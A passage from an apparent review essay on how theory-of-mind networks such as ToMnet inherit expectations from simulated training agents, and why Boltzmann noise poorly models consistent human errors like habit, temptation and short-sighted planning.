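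The correct answers come from an algorithm in which each character believes the object is where it was when they left. If Jack was in the room when Oliver left, Jack knows what Oliver believes. If Jack had already gone, he assumes that Oliver believes the same as he does. Wang and Wang trained the model only on questions about what one character believes. In stories with three containers, it then correctly answered 56% to 79% of questions about what one character thinks another believes, compared with 33% for guessing.

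These stories are a counterexample to the premise as far as action is concerned. No character chooses a container for a reason, so a network trained on the stories learns nothing about efficient action. But it does learn about beliefs, and it learns about them from characters who have perfect memories and never misread what they see.

The earlier *Theory of Machine Networks* (2018) uses systems that are even less like rational agents. It adapts ToMnet's approach to complex but fully deterministic systems, partly on the idea that a mind might also work like a machine. Predicting such a system doesn't require assuming that it has a goal.

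#### Simulated households

Researchers also use simulated behaviour to test networks trained on other data. In *MMToM-QA*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) created questions about a person's activity in a household and found that large language models still lacked a robust theory of mind. Their own method combines language models with inverse planning.

*MuMA-ToM* (2024) describes how to produce household scenes for such a test. The simulator VirtualHome places two agents in a home, where one may try to help the other, hinder it or pursue its own goal. Each sees only part of the home and does not know the other's goal. A system that combines planning, goal inference and language models chooses what the agents do and say. The paper cites earlier work that found activities in VirtualHome to be similar to those of real people. This supports the choice of activities, but a realistic activity can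 still lack the mistakes people make while doing it.

Language models can also be the simulated agents. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models household tasks that required them to work out what their partners knew. No model succeeded on all three attempts at any task in the harder half of the benchmark. The researchers traced 93% of the failures they examined to five recurring problems, such as withholding information that a partner needed or ignoring what a partner could not do. They did not train a theory-of-mind network on this behaviour. A network trained on it would learn from agents that make many systematic errors, though not necessarily the errors people make.

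### The sources of behaviour compared

The table compares eight of these systems, with a row for each kind of agent that ToMnet learned from. The eight are a sample, so the table cannot show how common each kind of agent is in the field.

| System | Who acted | What they pursued | Departures from the best action | Source of labels | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMnet, Rabinowitz and colleagues | Random agents | Nothing | No best action exists | Actions | New random agents |
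| ToMnet, Rabinowitz and colleagues | Planning agents | Their own rewards | None | Actions, objects reached and squares visited | New planning agents |
| ToMnet, Rabinowitz and colleagues | Reinforcement learners | A marked square, then a favourite object | Limited sight or memory, small learned errors | The same, plus the agents' belief reports | New reinforcement learners |
| CogToM, in the account of Mao and colleagues | Random agents and reinforcement learners | Nothing, or the most valuable object | Random moves in one group | Objects reached and paths | Gridworld agents |
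| Trait-ToM, Nguyen and colleagues | Scripted agents | A key and door of one colour | Random search in half the types | The agents' scripts | Scripted agents |
| *MuMA-ToM* | Pairs of household agents | Their own goals, or helping or hindering | Partial knowledge | Goals set in advance | Simulated scenes, which form the test |
| ToMCAT, Sequeira and colleagues | Trained cooks | Seven sets of rewards | Added randomness, one cook without rewards | Reward weights and game records | Trained cooks |
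| Wang and Wang | Characters in stories | Nothing | No best action exists | An algorithm | Stories with harder questions |
| *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* | Trained cooks | Soup and random extra rewards | Whatever errors training left | Events in the game | Ten new trained cooks |
| Doering and colleagues | Simulated pedestrians | Preferred activities and places | Slightly longer routes, fixed false beliefs | The simulator's settings | Simulated pedestrians |

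None of these experiments used human behaviour for training or testing, although other researchers have trained networks on it. The rationality assumption mostly holds for the simulated agents that have goals. When these agents don't take the best action, it is mainly because of randomness or missing information, and some of their actions only seem irrational because their goals are unusual.

The table includes almost no agents like the habitual commuter, who has an ordinary goal and knows the facts but makes the same avoidable mistake every day. The closest example is the slow reactions of ToMnet's reinforcement learners, which barely reduce their reward. So the premise is too strong if it means that every training agent is rational, but a weaker version holds. In these populations, an agent that repeatedly takes a long detour nearly always has a reason for it or doesn't know the relevant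 facts.

### Why researchers simulate

The most important reason for using simulated agents is that the programmer can look up each agent's actual goals and beliefs. Doering and colleagues point out that real records of behaviour don't label what people believed or wanted. Without such labels, nobody can tell whether a network has inferred a mental state or merely picked up a pattern that correlates with it.

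The belief labels differ in whether the labelled belief affects the agent's behaviour. In the simulation by Doering and colleagues, a belief that a café has closed removes it from the places a pedestrian might visit, so the belief helps to cause the walk. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on belief reports from an extra output of the agent, which they had trained to predict where the objects really were. This output drew on the same internal state as the agent's actions but had no effect on them, so an agent could in principle report one belief and act on another.

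Simulation also produces large amounts of behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained most of their networks on two million batches of 16 examples, which gives the 32 million samples that Jara-Ettinger criticised. Wang and Wang used more than a million training examples for each level of difficulty. Sequeira and colleagues recorded 21,000 games of up to 200 steps each, so the network could try to predict a partner's action at up to 4.2 million steps. People would take a long time to play that many games, and they would improve or get bored along the way.

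Researchers also value the control that simulation gives them, and Rabinowitz and colleagues cite it as their reason for working only in gridworlds. They could stop an agent at a chosen moment, swap objects without the agent seeing, and compare what it did with what it would have done without the swap. Doering and colleagues used this control for a harder test. They changed a belief or preference that their network had inferred halfway through a walk, and recorded where the network now expected the pedestrian to go. Then they gave the simulated pedestrian the same changed belief or preference and let the simulator choose. Nobody could run this test on the commuter, who cannot forget the short road and repeat the same morning. The network's top prediction matched the simulator's choice in only 6% to 22% of cases, and the simulator's choice was among the network's top five in 33% to 47%.

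These reasons for simulating agents do not require the agents to be rational. Shah and colleagues simulated agents with several human biases and still knew exactly what each agent wanted. A programmer could likewise make some of the simulated pedestrians repeat an old route out of habit after a shorter one opens, and the simulator would still record their goals and beliefs. Planners and reinforcement learning are convenient because they need only a reward to produce sensible behaviour. To simulate habit, the programmer also has to decide how many people have it, how long it lasts and how much extra walking they will put up with. The simulator can run with any of these numbers, so running it does not show which ones are true of people.

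## How a network takes its expectations from its training agents

The second premise of the inheritance argument is that a network takes its expectations about agents from its training agents. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest this when they compare ToMnet's weights to a prior and its character embedding to a posterior. Sequeira and colleagues later use the same comparison for their cooks, and *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes such networks as having a learned prior over plausible patterns of behaviour. The comparison can be taken literally, because one can work out which predictions would minimise these networks' training penalty.

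### From prediction errors to an average over agents

ToMnet assigns a probability to each available action. The penalty, called log loss or cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the action the agent then took. The penalty is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

Suppose a network learns from 1,000 commuters. On any given morning, 900 of them each have a 10% chance of taking the long road, and the other 100 always take it. The commuters aren't labeled by type. On the first morning, about 90 of the 900 and all of the 100 take the long road, for a total of about 190. On the second morning, about 9 of those 90 take it again, as do all of the 100. So about 109 of the 190 commuters who took the long road on the first morning, or 57.4%, take it again on the second.

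If the network gives the long road a probability of p in this situation, its average penalty is −0.574 ln p − 0.426 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.574. A prediction of 0.9 would raise the penalty from 0.68 to 1.04. Training therefore pushes the network towards 0.574, the true frequency among commuters who took the long road on the first morning. Commuters who always take the long road are only 10% of the population, but they make up 53% of this group.

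Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, derive the general result for networks that predict sequences. Applied to a theory-of-mind network, it is

P(a | s, h) = Σᵢ P(i | h) πᵢ(a | s)

Here a is the agent's next action, s is the current situation, and h is everything the network has seen this agent do. The sum runs over the training agents, numbered i. The policy πᵢ(a | s) is the probability that training agent i takes action a in situation s. If the agents have memory, it also depends on what they have seen earlier in the episode. P(i | h) is the weight of training agent i after the observed behaviour, and Bayes' rule gives it:

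P(i | h) = P(i) P(h | i) / Σⱼ P(j) P(h | j)

P(i) is the share of training examples that come from agent i, and P(h | i) is the probability that agent i would have behaved as observed. The denominator adds up the same product for every training agent j, so the weights sum to one. For the commuter seen once on the long road, the prediction is 0.526 × 1 + 0.474 × 0.1, which is again 0.574.

Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* that no other prediction does as well. The extra penalty for predicting anything else equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero only when the two are the same. They also prove that a network without memory cannot in general make these predictions, because the weights in them depend on past behaviour. ToMnet's character net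 provides that memory.

Inverse planning also uses Bayes' rule to weigh explanations, but the modeller lists the possible explanations, whereas a theory-of-mind network gets them from its training agents. Whoever chooses those agents therefore determines which explanations are available to the network, even if they never write down a formula for how agents make decisions.

The result also applies to attributing beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on its agents' belief reports, again using cross-entropy, so its best possible prediction is the average of what the training agents would report, weighted as before.

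### A thousand agents that act at random

The proof applies to the best possible network, and a real one may fall short of it. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested how close ToMnet comes by using their random agents, for which they could calculate the exact Bayesian answer.

Rabinowitz and colleagues drew each agent's five action probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. Its concentration parameter, α, controls how even the lists tend to be. At α = 0.01, nearly every agent has one action it almost always takes, while at α = 3 most agents spread their moves more evenly. The researchers called the agents drawn with one value of α a species. For each species, they sampled 1,000 agents and trained a separate ToMnet on them.

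For every agent, the network received between zero and ten past episodes, each cut down to a single situation and the action the agent took there. It then predicted the agent's first action on a new map. The researchers left out the mental state net because the task didn't need it. Training used 40,000 batches of 16 examples.

Exact inference is simple here. If an agent has taken action a on n of N occasions, the probability that it takes a next is

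(n + α) / (N + 5α)

An observer that follows this rule behaves as if it had seen each of the five actions α times before the agent's first move. After observing a single action, it assigns a probability of (1 + α) / (1 + 5α) to a repeat, which is about 0.96 for α = 0.01 and 0.25 for α = 3.

The table applies the rule to an agent that has been seen going left. The last column assumes that half of the training agents come from each species.

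| Observed so far | Chance of left next, α = 0.01 | α = 3 | Half from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Left | 96% | 25% | 61% |
| Left twice | 98% | 29% | 84% |
| Left five times | 99% | 40% | 99% |
| Left, then up | 49% | 24% | 25% |

After seeing an agent step left once, the first observer is almost certain that the next step will also be to the left. The second observer learns almost nothing from that one step and would need to see 285 steps to the left in a row to be 96% sure of another. Both reason correctly from the same evidence, and their conclusions differ only because they were trained on different populations of agents.

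ToMnet's predictions closely matched those of exact inference, before it had seen an agent act and after one or five observations of the same action. The network compressed each agent's record into two numbers, which separated the agents by the action they had taken most often. Exact inference needs only the counts of the five actions, so the network had kept roughly the right information.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then tested each network on other species. Each one predicted its own species best, and its errors on the others were about as large as those of exact inference with the wrong α. These errors are larger when an observer trained on highly predictable agents meets unpredictable ones than in the reverse case, and the observer can do much worse than guessing. After one observed action, an observer that expects α = 0.01 and meets agents with α = 3 has an average log loss of 3.50. The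 right expectation would give 1.60, and assigning equal probability to the five actions would give 1.61. An observer that expects α = 3 and meets agents with α = 0.01 has a loss of 1.40, compared with 0.21 for the right expectation.

The last test used one network trained on both extreme species. It learned that agents come in two kinds and adjusted its inferences accordingly, as the table's last column shows. If an agent's second action repeats its first, the agent probably belongs to the predictable species (79%), and if not, it almost certainly belongs to the other (95%).

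Rabinowitz and colleagues write that there should be "nothing surprising" about this match, given more general results about networks of this kind. Other experiments support them. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) found that networks trained in this way behave like exact Bayesian agents and share a similar computational structure. Feder and Urbanke (*Learning Source Structure*, 2026) trained one network on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time and another on coins with any bias. When they tested both on coins of the first kind, the first network needed 2.293 fewer bits than the second over 256 predictions, close to the 2.290 that exact inference predicts.

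### When every training agent is optimal

ToMnet could learn to predict rational behaviour from its planning agents, but not from its random ones, because the planning agents were all optimal and differed only in their rewards. Averaging over such agents amounts to averaging over possible rewards while assuming a perfect planner for each. The network therefore makes the same predictions as inverse planning, even though it has no built-in planner.

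The habitual commuter has no counterpart in such a population. Suppose that all 1,000 training commuters choose the best road for themselves. Of these, 990 want only coffee and little walking, so they always take the short road. The other 10 love trees enough to prefer the long one. The network then observes the habitual commuter taking the long road on a single morning. None of the 990 would have done this, so the weight it gives them falls to zero, and the weight it gives the tree-lovers rises from 1% to 100%. A Boltzmann observer would have kept some weight on the 990, because it allows for random errors.

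The network now correctly predicts the long road for the next morning. It represents the error as an unusual preference, and a test of its predictions would not reveal this problem.

Suppose the training examples also include days after the council has cut the trees down, when the tree-lovers take the short road like everyone else. The habitual commuter still takes the long road, which no training agent would do once the trees were gone. P(h | i) is therefore zero for all of them, and the formula divides zero by zero. A real network will still output a number. If it had given the long road a probability of 0.001, it would receive a penalty of 6.9. But its training doesn't determine what it will predict for the next day after seeing this choice.

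None of the studies described here ran this experiment, but prediction tasks without agents show both outcomes. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, used a set-up much like ToMnet's random agents. Their network predicted the colour of balls drawn from urns, each with its own fixed probabilities for 12 colours. To find out what the network had inferred about an urn, they had it continue the sequence of draws many times and counted the colours in each completed sequence. When a network trained on only eight urns saw draws from a new one, it interpreted the new urn as one of those eight, and its inferences roughly matched what an exact average over the eight would give.

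Feder and Urbanke produced the second outcome, lasting surprise. In their training sequences, each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of values that changed independently. They then shuffled the symbols' labels, which broke this independence. An observer that can consider only independent pairs will never fully learn the new pattern. For one kind of sequence, they calculated that such an observer would always lose 2.237 bits per symbol compared with one that knew the true pattern. After 1,024 symbols, their network was losing 2.309 bits per symbol, and exact inference on the same sequences was losing 2.299.

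In the same paper, researchers trained a network on sequences whose rules stayed fixed, then changed the rules partway through a test sequence. The network adapted as slowly as an exact observer that assumes the rules never change. Even after 768 more symbols, its loss was 0.35 bits per symbol higher than it would have been had the rules stayed the same. ToMnet's planning agents also had fixed preferences, so a network trained on them would probably be slow to recognise that a person had changed their mind.

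### Where the derivation stops applying

The derivation determines what the network should predict only in situations that occur in training. Training doesn't penalise predictions about other situations, so two networks can do equally well in training and still disagree about them. Ortega and colleagues point out that accuracy on inputs that never occurred in training depends on how well the network generalises. That depends on its architecture and on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts its weights. The derivation therefore can't establish whether theory-of-mind networks expect sensible behaviour in new situations, so this has to be tested.

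Even within training, the result depends on two conditions set out by Genewein and colleagues. Some setting of the network's weights must produce the right predictions, and training must find it. Ortega and colleagues call the assumption that training finds the best solution "very strong". In one of Feder and Urbanke's harder tasks, two-layer networks did slightly worse than an observer that ignores the structure the sequences had in common, while eight-layer networks with more training came close to exact inference. They also caution that matching the loss of exact inference does not show that a network carries out the same computation.

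A more serious objection is that networks sometimes learn more than the average over their training examples. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) describes networks trained to predict the outputs of linear functions from a few examples. Each function had eight hidden coefficients, and the number of functions in the training set varied. With up to about 64 functions, the networks behaved like an exact average over those functions and did badly on new ones, but with more they began to depart from this average. Beyond a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, further training data brought them closer to the best predictor for all functions of this kind, including ones they had never seen. This made their results on their own training task slightly worse.

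The threshold depended on the network and the training method as well as the data. It fell when the researchers penalised large weights more heavily and rose when they added layers to the network. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains such shifts as a trade-off between how well a prediction strategy fits the training data and how complex it is. Further training can also reverse the shift. With 32 training urns, the network that Aswadi and colleagues studied first came close to the best predictor for all urns, but later specialised in the 32 it was trained on.

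These results weaken the argument from missing agents, because a network can predict an agent well even if that agent was not in the training population. But the new functions in the experiment by Raventós and colleagues were still linear, with coefficients drawn from the same distribution. The closest equivalent for ToMnet would be a planning agent with a new combination of rewards. A habitual agent differs in how it gets from rewards to actions, so it is more like a nonlinear function. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) reports that networks trained on many classes of functions generalised to classes outside their training. However, those classes were built from the same components as the training classes, so the finding does not settle whether a network trained on planners can generalise to habitual agents.

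### What a wider mix would have to contain

An obvious response is to train on a wider mix of agents, and ToMnet's results give this some support. When the training population included the greedy agents, which had a high penalty for moving, the network no longer treated an agent's choice of the nearest object as firm evidence of a preference for it, since the agent might have chosen it to avoid moving farther. The network mostly predicted that the agent would take whatever was near next time.

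The training population would have to include agents that have ordinary goals but repeatedly make the same avoidable error. Unusual goals do not produce such errors, and neither does random noise, because a random error one morning does not make the same error more likely the next. Each kind of error would also have to occur with many different goals. If every habitual commuter in the population also loved trees, the network would have no basis for distinguishing the habit from the love of trees.

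Laidlaw and Dragan note that the simulated partners used to train a cooperative machine must be diverse enough to prepare it for real people, but not so diverse that cooperation becomes impossible. Their alternative, which applies the exponential formula to whole policies, predicted real Overcooked players far better than Boltzmann rationality did, but it relied on knowing what the players wanted. When the goal is unknown, a long walk every morning could come from an odd policy or an odd goal.

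The widest possible mix of training agents would contain every behaviour a computer can produce. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) moves in this direction by training networks on sequences generated by programs. A mix of all possible programs would include a habitual commuter, and the remaining problem would be how much weight that agent gets.

The proportions of agent types in the training population matter because some types behave identically until something changes. A commuter who has never heard of the short road takes the long one every morning, and so does a commuter who takes it out of habit. Observing more of these mornings can't help the network tell them apart, so the odds it gives each explanation stay at their ratio in the training population. Suppose that population has nine uninformed commuters for every habitual one, and only the uninformed ones switch when somebody mentions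 the short road. The network will then predict a 90% chance of a switch. If the two types are equally common, it will predict 50%. In each case the network has learned its training population perfectly, but the programmer could have picked either ratio without knowing anything about real commuters.

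## Random noise as a substitute for human error

Programmers can easily add mistakes to a training population by making agents act partly at random, ending their training early, or limiting how much they see or how far ahead they plan. Each method produces a different pattern of mistakes, and few of these patterns resemble the mistakes that people repeat.

### Four ways to make an agent err

The noise is usually added with the Boltzmann formula. With β = 2, an agent choosing between two options takes the worse one 12% of the time if it is worse by 1, 0.25% of the time if it is worse by 3, and about once in 22,000 choices if it is worse by 5.

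A programmer can instead give the agent a fixed chance of a random move. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), the agent usually carries out the action it planned but sometimes takes one of the other available actions. In one of the paper's games, a 5% chance of such a slip best matched how people interpreted the agent's behaviour. The chance of an error doesn't depend on how serious it would be, so a commuter simulated this way would be as likely to step into traffic as onto the grass.

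Half-trained agents make more consistent errors than agents with random noise. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, trained some of their gridworld agents by Q-learning, which keeps a table rating each move on each square. Every rating starts at zero, and experience corrects it. If training stopped halfway, the ratings for rarely visited squares would still be wrong. An agent that always takes the highest-rated move would then make the same wrong turn every time it reached such a square.

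In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches an agent while it is still learning. They assume either that the agent's average shortfall shrinks towards zero or that its behaviour settles into Boltzmann choice, and they prove when the observer can and cannot be sure of inferring its preferences. Under both assumptions the agent improves with practice, unlike the commuter, whose habit only gets stronger.

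An agent with limited sight makes errors because it lacks a fact, and those errors stop when the fact comes into view. An agent with limited search has the whole map but considers only the next few moves. It goes wrong wherever something important lies beyond those moves, and it tends to favour whatever is near. It can make even very serious errors, because it never looks far enough ahead to find their consequences.

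### Three properties of noise

Boltzmann errors are independent from step to step. They have no preferred direction, so two equally bad detours are equally likely. They are rare when a move is much worse than the best one. An agent that moves at random with a fixed probability makes errors with the first two properties but not the third.

The errors that people repeat generally lack the first two properties and often the third. A person who gives in to a nearby temptation tends to err in the same direction the next day. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could accurately predict when this person will smoke and still be wrong about what they value.

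High stakes and long practice don't necessarily prevent such errors. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods for inferring rewards, cites work that traces suboptimal play by professional tennis players to distorted beliefs. People also stop searching too early. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which time pressure made people plan less far ahead and a large loss could stop them from exploring what came after it. Someone who plans this way will keep missing gains that follow a large loss.

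| Source of error | Independent from step to step? | No preferred direction? | Rare when costly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed chance of a random move | Yes | Yes | No |
| Half-trained agent, frozen | No | No | Depends on what it has tried |
| Short search | No | No | Only if the cost is near enough to find |
| Nearby temptation | No | No | Only if the cost comes soon |
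| Misjudged odds | No | No | Not if the agent misjudges the danger |
| Habit | No | No | Not necessarily |

### Four mornings on the long road

Assuming that errors are independent does the most harm when an observer has to infer what someone wants. Suppose the short road is better for the habitual commuter by 1, and an observer assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 2. The observer considers only this preference and its reverse, in which the long road is better by 1. Before the first morning, the observer puts the odds against the reversed preference at 1,000 to 1.

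A commuter who prefers the short road takes the long one with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12. If the preference is reversed, the probability is 0.88. Each morning on the long road therefore multiplies the odds of a reversed preference by 0.88/0.12, which is e², or about 7.4. The odds against a reversed preference fall to 135 to 1 after one morning, 18 to 1 after two and 2.5 to 1 after three. After four, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of a reversed preference.

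The observer multiplies the evidence from the four mornings as if the commuter had made a new decision each time. If the commuter decided once, long ago, and has repeated that choice since, the last three mornings add very little evidence. A theory-of-mind network trained on Boltzmann agents with these two preferences, in these proportions, would ideally reach the same odds as the observer, because its best prediction is an average over those agents.

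Lowering β only delays the mistake. At β = 0.5, each morning multiplies the odds by 1.65, so the reversed preference becomes the more likely explanation after 14 mornings instead of four. The observer would also have to expect a commuter who prefers the short road to take the wrong one 38% of the time. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes adjusting β instead of keeping it fixed, which can reduce the influence of unreliable choices. But even at β = 0, the model expects the worse of two options only half the time. If the observer fits β separately for each explanation, ten identical mornings still favour the reversed preference by up to 1,024 to 1.

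### Habits and other consistent quirks

Suppose instead that the observer thinks 1% of commuters always take the long road from habit, whichever road they prefer, and the rest follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 2. Four mornings on the long road then multiply the odds of a reversed preference by 59 instead of 2,981. Further mornings on the long road never raise this factor, because the observer increasingly attributes them to habit, which is equally likely under both preferences. So the odds against a reversed preference never fall below about 17 to 1.

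*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a model of people that a robot might use, in which a person sometimes follows a habitual default and otherwise makes Boltzmann choices. The calculation above works only if the habit is a lasting trait of the person. If the model instead sampled separately each morning whether the commuter acts from habit, the mornings would be independent again, and observing enough of them would still reverse the inferred preference.

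Habits can also come from how an agent remembers. Nguyen and Gonzalez simulated agents that choose by recalling past experiences, and recall recent and frequent ones most easily. When such an agent reaches an object, it credits the result equally to every move on the way, except moves into walls or obstacles. A roundabout trip that ends well can therefore reinforce every turn along it. This could produce something like the commuter's habit, although they did not design the agents for that purpose.

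Laidlaw and Dragan's distribution over whole policies represents consistent behaviour without specifying its cause. They tested it on recordings of people playing Overcooked in three kitchens. In all three, Boltzmann predictions were no better than random guessing. The policy distribution predicted players' actions nearly as well as a network trained to imitate other human players, even though it was not trained on human games and used less than three minutes of play from the person it was predicting.

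The more accurate version of this method resembles a theory-of-mind network. Laidlaw and Dragan generated thousands of games by simulated players, each with its own consistent policy, and trained a neural network to predict a player's next action from all the player's previous actions. The result shows that simulated agents can prepare a network for real people's repeated errors. But the researchers already knew what the players wanted. Their method also assumes that people are probably close to optimal, so it may fail for someone who plays very badly.

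### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which reduces a reward's value the longer the agent has to wait for it. The value of a reward d steps away is divided by 1 + kd, where k sets how strongly the agent discounts the future. The usual alternative, exponential discounting, multiplies the value by the same factor for every step of delay, and it never makes an agent change its mind merely because time has passed. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) cites extensive behavioural research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

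Suppose k = 1, a vegetarian café is worth 10 to Alice, and a donut shop on the way is worth 6. When the shop is four steps away and the café six, the donut is worth 6/5 = 1.2 to her and the café 10/7 = 1.43, so she sets out for the café. At the shop door, the donut is worth 6 and the café, two steps away, is worth 10/3 = 3.33, so she goes in. An agent that foresees this, like Beth in the paper's example, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

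The model infers an agent's preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise together. In one test, an agent chose the donut shop on two trips and the café on a third. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people drew the same conclusion. A version of the model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts and could account for the café trip only as noise.

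This evidence is modest, because the 54% had a margin of error of 7 points and people may have been evenly split. The agent was also simulated, so the result is evidence about how people interpret behaviour. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

The agent's route can also have explanations other than temptation. When people knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had gone to the café before, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Without this background, they more often thought that the agent had a false belief about which shops were open or preferred the second donut shop. The model ranked the explanations similarly. Temptation explains Alice's route only if she prefers the café to the donut enough to set out for it, but not enough to resist the donut shop.

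### Searches that stop early

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues limit how much their agent can plan. The agent draws a random search budget, explores possible moves until the budget runs out, follows the most promising partial plan and then plans again. It usually carries out its plan exactly, so its errors come mostly from the planning.

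They tested the limited-planner model on a maze game in which the agent wants one of three gems and can use each key only once. A short-sighted agent may use its only key to get closer to a gem and then find a second locked door. Eight people watched ten of these games, six of which included detours or failures, and judged which gem the agent wanted. The model's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann observer. After the agent turned back for a key, the Boltzmann observer still gave a high probability to a gem that the agent had walked away from, because its noise model made undoing earlier moves fairly likely.

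Alanqary and colleagues extended the model to allow mistakes in goals and actions as well as plans. In one maze, the agent opened the first door on the way to the red gem, which made the gem unreachable. People and the extended model both immediately inferred that its goal was the red gem. The Boltzmann observer's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach. In a second game, the agent was stacking lettered blocks to spell a word and produced "paer". People inferred that it meant "pear", while the Boltzmann observer favoured words like "reap", which took fewer moves to spell from there.

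Across 16 sequences in each game, the extended model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with those of 18 people in one game and at 0.86 with those of 27 people in the other. To also test the method against known goals, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recorded five people playing both games. Three-quarters of the way through a game, their method ranked the true goal first in 79% of the maze games (guessing would give 33%) and 73% of the block games (guessing would give 20%).

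Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, identify a more basic problem with Boltzmann choice, which is that the probability of an action depends on how good the action is but not on how hard that is to work out. In their example, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one but goes for the blue star when the route to the orange one is harder to find, even if it is not a longer route. Their model infers how much searching each agent does when it plans.

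In simulated mazes, where agents searched between 1 and 20 steps ahead, this model predicted 44% of moves and a Boltzmann model predicted 20%. The comparison favoured this model because the researchers had used it to generate the agents. Its gains on human data were much smaller. In chess, with players grouped by rating, it predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for a model that adjusted a different search setting and 42.1% for a network that imitated players without searching. In a game where people described colours to a partner, it was sometimes slightly worse than the Boltzmann model. The search budgets it inferred were still plausible, since they rose with chess players' ratings and with the time available for each move.

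Kim and colleagues found larger gains by letting the planning depth vary from moment to moment. They recorded 52 people crossing a simulated road and used existing recordings of 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their method learns one set of rewards and several planners that look different distances ahead, then learns which planners best predict people's actions in each situation. On episodes held out from training, it predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions, compared with 54.9% for the standard method, and 71.8% of the drivers' actions, compared with 62.9%.

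In these tasks, the better model of planning improved prediction, but the rewards it inferred were consistent with those from the standard method. Kim and colleagues also found that inferred planning depth correlated with pedestrians' self-reported anxiety and drivers' self-reported impulsivity, which suggests that the depth reflects something real about the person.

### Misjudged odds and overlooked dangers

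An agent can also plan well using the wrong probabilities. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan) simulates optimism by increasing the agent's estimate of each outcome's probability according to how good the outcome is. At one setting, if a good outcome is worth 1 more than a bad one and has a true probability of 20%, the agent acts as if the probability were 40%. It overestimates the probability in this way every time it faces the gamble.

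*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates drivers who leave some objects out of their plans. A driver earns 100 points for reaching a goal and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, and ice makes the car slip sideways 40% of the time. The best route avoids both patches of ice. A driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses the first patch but avoids the second, while one with a strong tendency crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars. Boltzmann choice would rarely produce a mistake that loses this much reward.

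Banerjee and colleagues then tried to recover these tendencies from 125 trips by each of 1,000 simulated drivers. They recovered a tendency to ignore traffic cones, which carried a penalty of only 10 if hit, more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Even biased drivers usually notice an object that matters a great deal, so the bias affects their routes less. The most dangerous biases may therefore be among the hardest to detect from ordinary driving.

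A known bias can make someone's preferences easier to infer. Chan and colleagues simulated eight departures from perfect planning, including Boltzmann noise. For seven of them, an observer who knew the error and had enough data inferred the agent's rewards more accurately than from a perfect planner in at least one setting. In a driving task with four possible sets of rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whichever set it had, so the observer's log loss was 1.383, about the same as guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if its rewards favoured speed strongly enough, which reduced the loss to 0.690.

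This advantage depends on having a roughly correct model of the error. An observer that assumed Boltzmann choice for an agent with a different bias could make worse inferences than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In many cases, an observer did better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice even if it knew the kind of bias but not its strength, or confused two forms of short-sightedness. All these agents were simulated, because the researchers had no independent way to know what real people wanted.

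### Where noise is good enough

Noise is still useful in a training population. Boltzmann choice gives every action some probability, so the observer has some explanation for any behaviour, whereas an observer trained only on optimal agents may have none for a long walk. Noise is also easy to specify because it adds only one number to a planner. However, it can be slow to run. In the gem maze, the Boltzmann observer had to evaluate possible states in advance and took an average of 7 seconds per step, compared with 0.86 seconds for the limited planner.

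Random errors can also reveal how strongly an agent prefers one option to another. A perfect planner always takes the short road, whether it is better by 1 or by 3. A Boltzmann agent with β = 1 takes the long road 27% of the time when the difference is 1 and 5% of the time when it is 3, so an observer who knows β can estimate the strength of the preference from how often the agent makes mistakes.

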